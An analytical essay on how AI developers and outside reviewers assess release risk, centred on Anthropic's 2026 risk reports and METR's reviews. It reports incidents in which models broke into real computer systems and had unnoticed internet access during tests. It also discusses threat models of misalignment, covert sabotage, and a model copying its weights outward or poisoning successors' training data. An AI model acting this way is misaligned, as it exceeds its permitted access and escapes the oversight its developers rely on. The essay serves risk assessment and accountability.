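The rule also determines how much evidence each assessor needs. Under it, an assessor should approve when p is below B/L, which is 1 in 500 for the first assessor and 1 in 5,000 for the second. With n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If both assessors want that bound to be below their limit, the first needs about 1,500 clean trials and the second about 15,000, so 5,000 clean trials would be enough only for the first.

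Some disagreements about L are factual. One assessor may have counted only the harm to customers and forgotten bystanders, and would revise the figure if someone pointed this out. Other disagreements are about values, as when two people agree on how many would be hurt but disagree about how to weigh injuries against cheaper software. For irreversible disasters, some people also reject the rule itself and want a fixed limit on the probability, however large the benefit.

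A third option can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose the developer could release the model with filters and restricted access, which would reduce the benefit to 0.8 units and the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000. The expected gains are then:

| Option | Harm put at 500 units | Harm put at 5,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Release without restrictions | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
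| Release with restrictions | 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |

Both assessors should now choose the restricted release, although they still disagree about the harm, because it is the best choice for any estimate between about 222 and 8,000 units. Below that range the restrictions aren't worth imposing, and above it even the restricted model is too dangerous.

### Treating a doubtful danger as real

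In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the weights. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these measures, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It made the same kind of decision in 2026, when it treated another threshold as crossed because Claude Mythos 5.1's results on biology were mixed.

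The reasoning is sensible if one possible mistake is sufficiently worse than the other, and a missing filter could contribute to an epidemic, while an unnecessary one would annoy some biologists. But the policy also means that evaluators must find evidence of safety before the developer can omit safeguards, whereas under the opposite default they must find evidence of danger before the developer adds them. Developers with different defaults would therefore classify two models differently even if both had the same inconclusive results.

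Anthropic applied precaution differently to Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised that every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 would get a sabotage risk report meeting a stricter standard. In the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its own policy. A rule like this means extra work on models that may not need it, but it leaves less room for a convenient judgement just before a release.

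Safeguards lower the risk only where they are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers lasted from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. If the restricted release in the example had a similar gap, its 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster would apply only to the traffic outside that gap.

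### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk rose during 2026. It rated the risk "very low" in February and, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The scale is too coarse for a change of label, or the lack of one, to show how much the risk has changed.

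The August rating comes at the end of a long argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The report defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after precautions. It then divides that total according to whether Anthropic knows about the misalignment, and whether unknown misalignment is pervasive or occurs only in narrow contexts. Each part is a product of three quantities:

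R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃.

Here p is the probability of that kind of misalignment, h the harm to expect if it occurs, and u the share of the harm that precautions would fail to prevent. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The models probably can't do much harm covertly.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm, and precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from it.
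3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Precautions would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from it.
4. Unknown misalignment in narrow contexts has a low expected harm, though Anthropic is less confident of this, and precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.
5. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe.
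6. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately is low.
7. On these claims the risk covered is very low, but because of increased uncertainty Anthropic rates it only as low.

Anthropic supports the third step with its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests.

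The last step looks odd, since the conclusion is worse than the one that the premises are said to support. It makes sense if the argument itself might be wrong. Let q be the probability that it is, r₁ the risk if the argument is sound and r₂ the risk if it isn't. Then the overall risk is

R = (1 − q) · r₁ + q · r₂.

As an invented example, if r₁ is 1 in 100,000, r₂ is 1 in 100 and q is 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000, much higher than the argument's own estimate. If an assessor trusts the argument slightly less and raises q to 5%, the overall risk becomes about 1 in 2,000, even though none of the premises has changed.

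The incidents were a good reason to trust it less, even though they caused no catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice its models had internet access during the tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, and he asks whether it would notice something worse. Much of the report's argument depends on Anthropic noticing. Anthropic also concedes that if the models have strong covert capabilities after all, many of its other claims fail too. The claims are therefore less independent than they look when listed, which makes it harder to keep q small.

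Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but disputes several of the steps. If Anthropic's models are pervasively misaligned and Anthropic doesn't know it, then it has badly misunderstood them, and expecting its precautions to work anyway seems optimistic. The fifth step relies on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer or poisoning the training data of its successors. Showing that each route is closed gives no reassurance about other routes, because Anthropic prepared for exactly those eight, so they aren't a fair sample. Mowshowitz also notes that the sixth step calls the risk from engineered misalignment "low". If the total includes that risk, it couldn't have been "very low" in any case.

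The two ratings may also assess slightly different things. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes the threat as sabotage, and its argument starts from expectations about the models based on earlier models and the incentives in training. By August, Anthropic described the threat as misalignment in high-stakes settings and started its argument from covert capabilities. This difference could explain some of the change in rating, though Anthropic attributes the change to uncertainty.

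### What METR had and what it concluded

METR had already reviewed the part of the February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

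METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but its published evidence did not justify the rating at the time.

The October review of the August report's misalignment section was similarly split. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

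That last doubt affects how much a reassuring assessment is worth. Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance to the risk being higher than "low". Suppose also that Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk is low, and 80% of the time if it is higher. After such a report, the chance that the risk is higher is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%.

The report has hardly changed anything. These numbers are invented, but any method that would give the same answer in both cases has this problem, however carefully people apply it.

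Anthropic and METR also gave the same rating for different reasons. If a model is safe because of good alignment training, a more capable successor with the same training may also be safe. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict stops applying as models become more capable. METR's agreement in October is therefore weak evidence that any future model will be safe.

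In November, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a risk threshold. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as low and said, with less confidence than before, that its models had not crossed the threshold for extra safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR called the early-warning threshold.

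These two findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

The dispute is partly about measurement. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's accompanying study as finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies inside that range. The comparison is rough. AI was probably responsible for most but not all of the acceleration, which biases the figure upwards, but researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, which biases it downwards. METR's study also describes October, three months after the date that the risk report covers.

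The dispute is also about the burden of proof. For biological weapons, Anthropic has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed it. If the same rule applied to automated research, METR's "plausible" would be enough. If Anthropic instead requires evidence that a model has probably crossed the threshold, a range from 1.3 to 3 might not be enough. Someone could defend different rules for the two dangers, perhaps because precautions against faster research are more burdensome, but that would be an argument about the consequences of error, not about the models.

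The evidence behind each of METR's reviews differed a great deal:

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's verdict | METR's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, May, on automated research | The February report, extra non-public material and later evidence, including METR's own tests | Very low risk | Very low risk, but inadequate evidence in the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October, on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Low risk | Low risk, mainly because of limited capabilities |
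| METR, November, on automated research | A private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data | Low risk, threshold not crossed | Low risk, but plausible that the models had crossed the threshold |

Anthropic could draw on its models, transcripts, training records and staff, while the public had the published reports. When these parties disagree, it can be hard to tell whether they have different standards or just different records, and only a disagreement over standards conflicts with the determination thesis. The November dispute could involve both. Anthropic wrote its verdict in August, and METR had until November to examine additional data.

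### Moving the thresholds

The August report also announced new wording for Anthropic's thresholds on automated research and on novel biological and chemical weapons. New wording can reverse a verdict even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if research has accelerated by a factor of 1.7, a model has crossed a threshold of 1.5 but not one of 2.

Mowshowitz finds the new wording on research harder to understand but acceptable. Mowshowitz is more worried about the new threshold for novel biological weapons, because it covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts. It might not cover a model that made such weapons easier to develop in some other way. Mowshowitz now expects leading developers to redefine a threshold if a seemingly harmless model technically crosses it, and thinks they would probably treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even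 if it technically hadn't.

Such flexibility can produce better decisions in individual cases, since nobody can foresee every model when drafting a rule. But a threshold is most useful when a developer wants to release a model and has an incentive to find reasons why the rule shouldn't apply. A developer who sets the threshold in advance doesn't know which model it will delay, and loses that advantage by rewriting it when a model comes near. Mowshowitz accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules, because nobody would adopt strict rules that they could never relax, but wants a higher bar for doing so, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold.

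A similar dispute concerns Anthropic's policy as a whole. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the policy's third version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both descriptions can be accurate. Under the earlier commitments, a lack of evidence would have counted against continuing, but now somebody has to decide what to do when evidence is lacking.

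### Who gains and who bears the harm

A developer that assesses its own model stands to gain from a favourable verdict. It may also bear only part of the harm if the verdict is wrong. Suppose it receives a share g of the benefit and suffers a share s of the harm. If it considers only its own interests, it will approve the release when

p · s · L < g · B.

The second assessor in the earlier example put the harm at 5,000 units and refused. A company could accept that figure and still approve if it got the whole benefit and bore a tenth of the harm. Its own expected loss would be 0.001 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 0.5 units, the same as for the assessor who put the harm at 500. No one would have to be dishonest about the evidence. The example doesn't show that developers reason this way, and Amodei lists decisions that Anthropic made for safety at a considerable commercial cost, including its strict biological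 safeguards.

Outside reviewers, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, can have conflicts too. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give embedded outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

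METR's reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, and it questioned a threshold verdict that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to keep. But these criticisms don't change the point about authority. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Readers still depended on Anthropic's choice not to use that power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't.

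The August report includes a review by Claude. One concern Claude raised was that the measurements Anthropic later used to assess the results of its training may have shaped the training itself. The objection is reasonable, though a favourable review from Claude would have counted for very little.

### Declared assumptions and public evidence

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) addresses part of the problem by proposing that regulation require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer might have to explain why it thinks it has considered every serious threat, why its test tasks are good stand-ins for real dangers, and why it believes it has drawn out a model's full capabilities. Development would have to stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or the developer couldn't justify its assumptions well enough.

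Anthropic's August report partly meets the first half of this. It states as a numbered claim that its list of threats is sufficient, and names ways the claim could be wrong, such as models being more aware of evaluations than Anthropic believes. This lets critics say exactly which step they reject. The second half is far more demanding. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Under a rule that stops development when assumptions lack enough support, that inadequacy could outweigh METR's low estimate of the risk. Whether that would be good depends on how bad it would be to stop needlessly and how bad it would be to continue wrongly, as Rudner's argument implies.

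Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying developers' claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies and outside investigators should instead produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, which is difficult in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about standards. Cotra expects them to balance safety against speed differently, since a catastrophe would harm them but they would gain much less from faster progress than the companies' employees would. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was careful or friendly, which is hard when the evaluator publishes only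 a verdict.

Developers have reasons for withholding some evidence. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted text that it thought would help people misuse its models, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. METR saw all the redacted text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Cotra accepts that transparency has limits. The Hugging Face investigators themselves published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code.

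Redaction can also make the public evidence misleading, even to a careful reader. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The conflict is sharpest for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the aim as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but arguably also a safety one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the risk METR was assessing. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

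This arrangement works reasonably well when the hidden evidence is easy to interpret, because readers then only have to trust METR not to lie. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore also have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting it.
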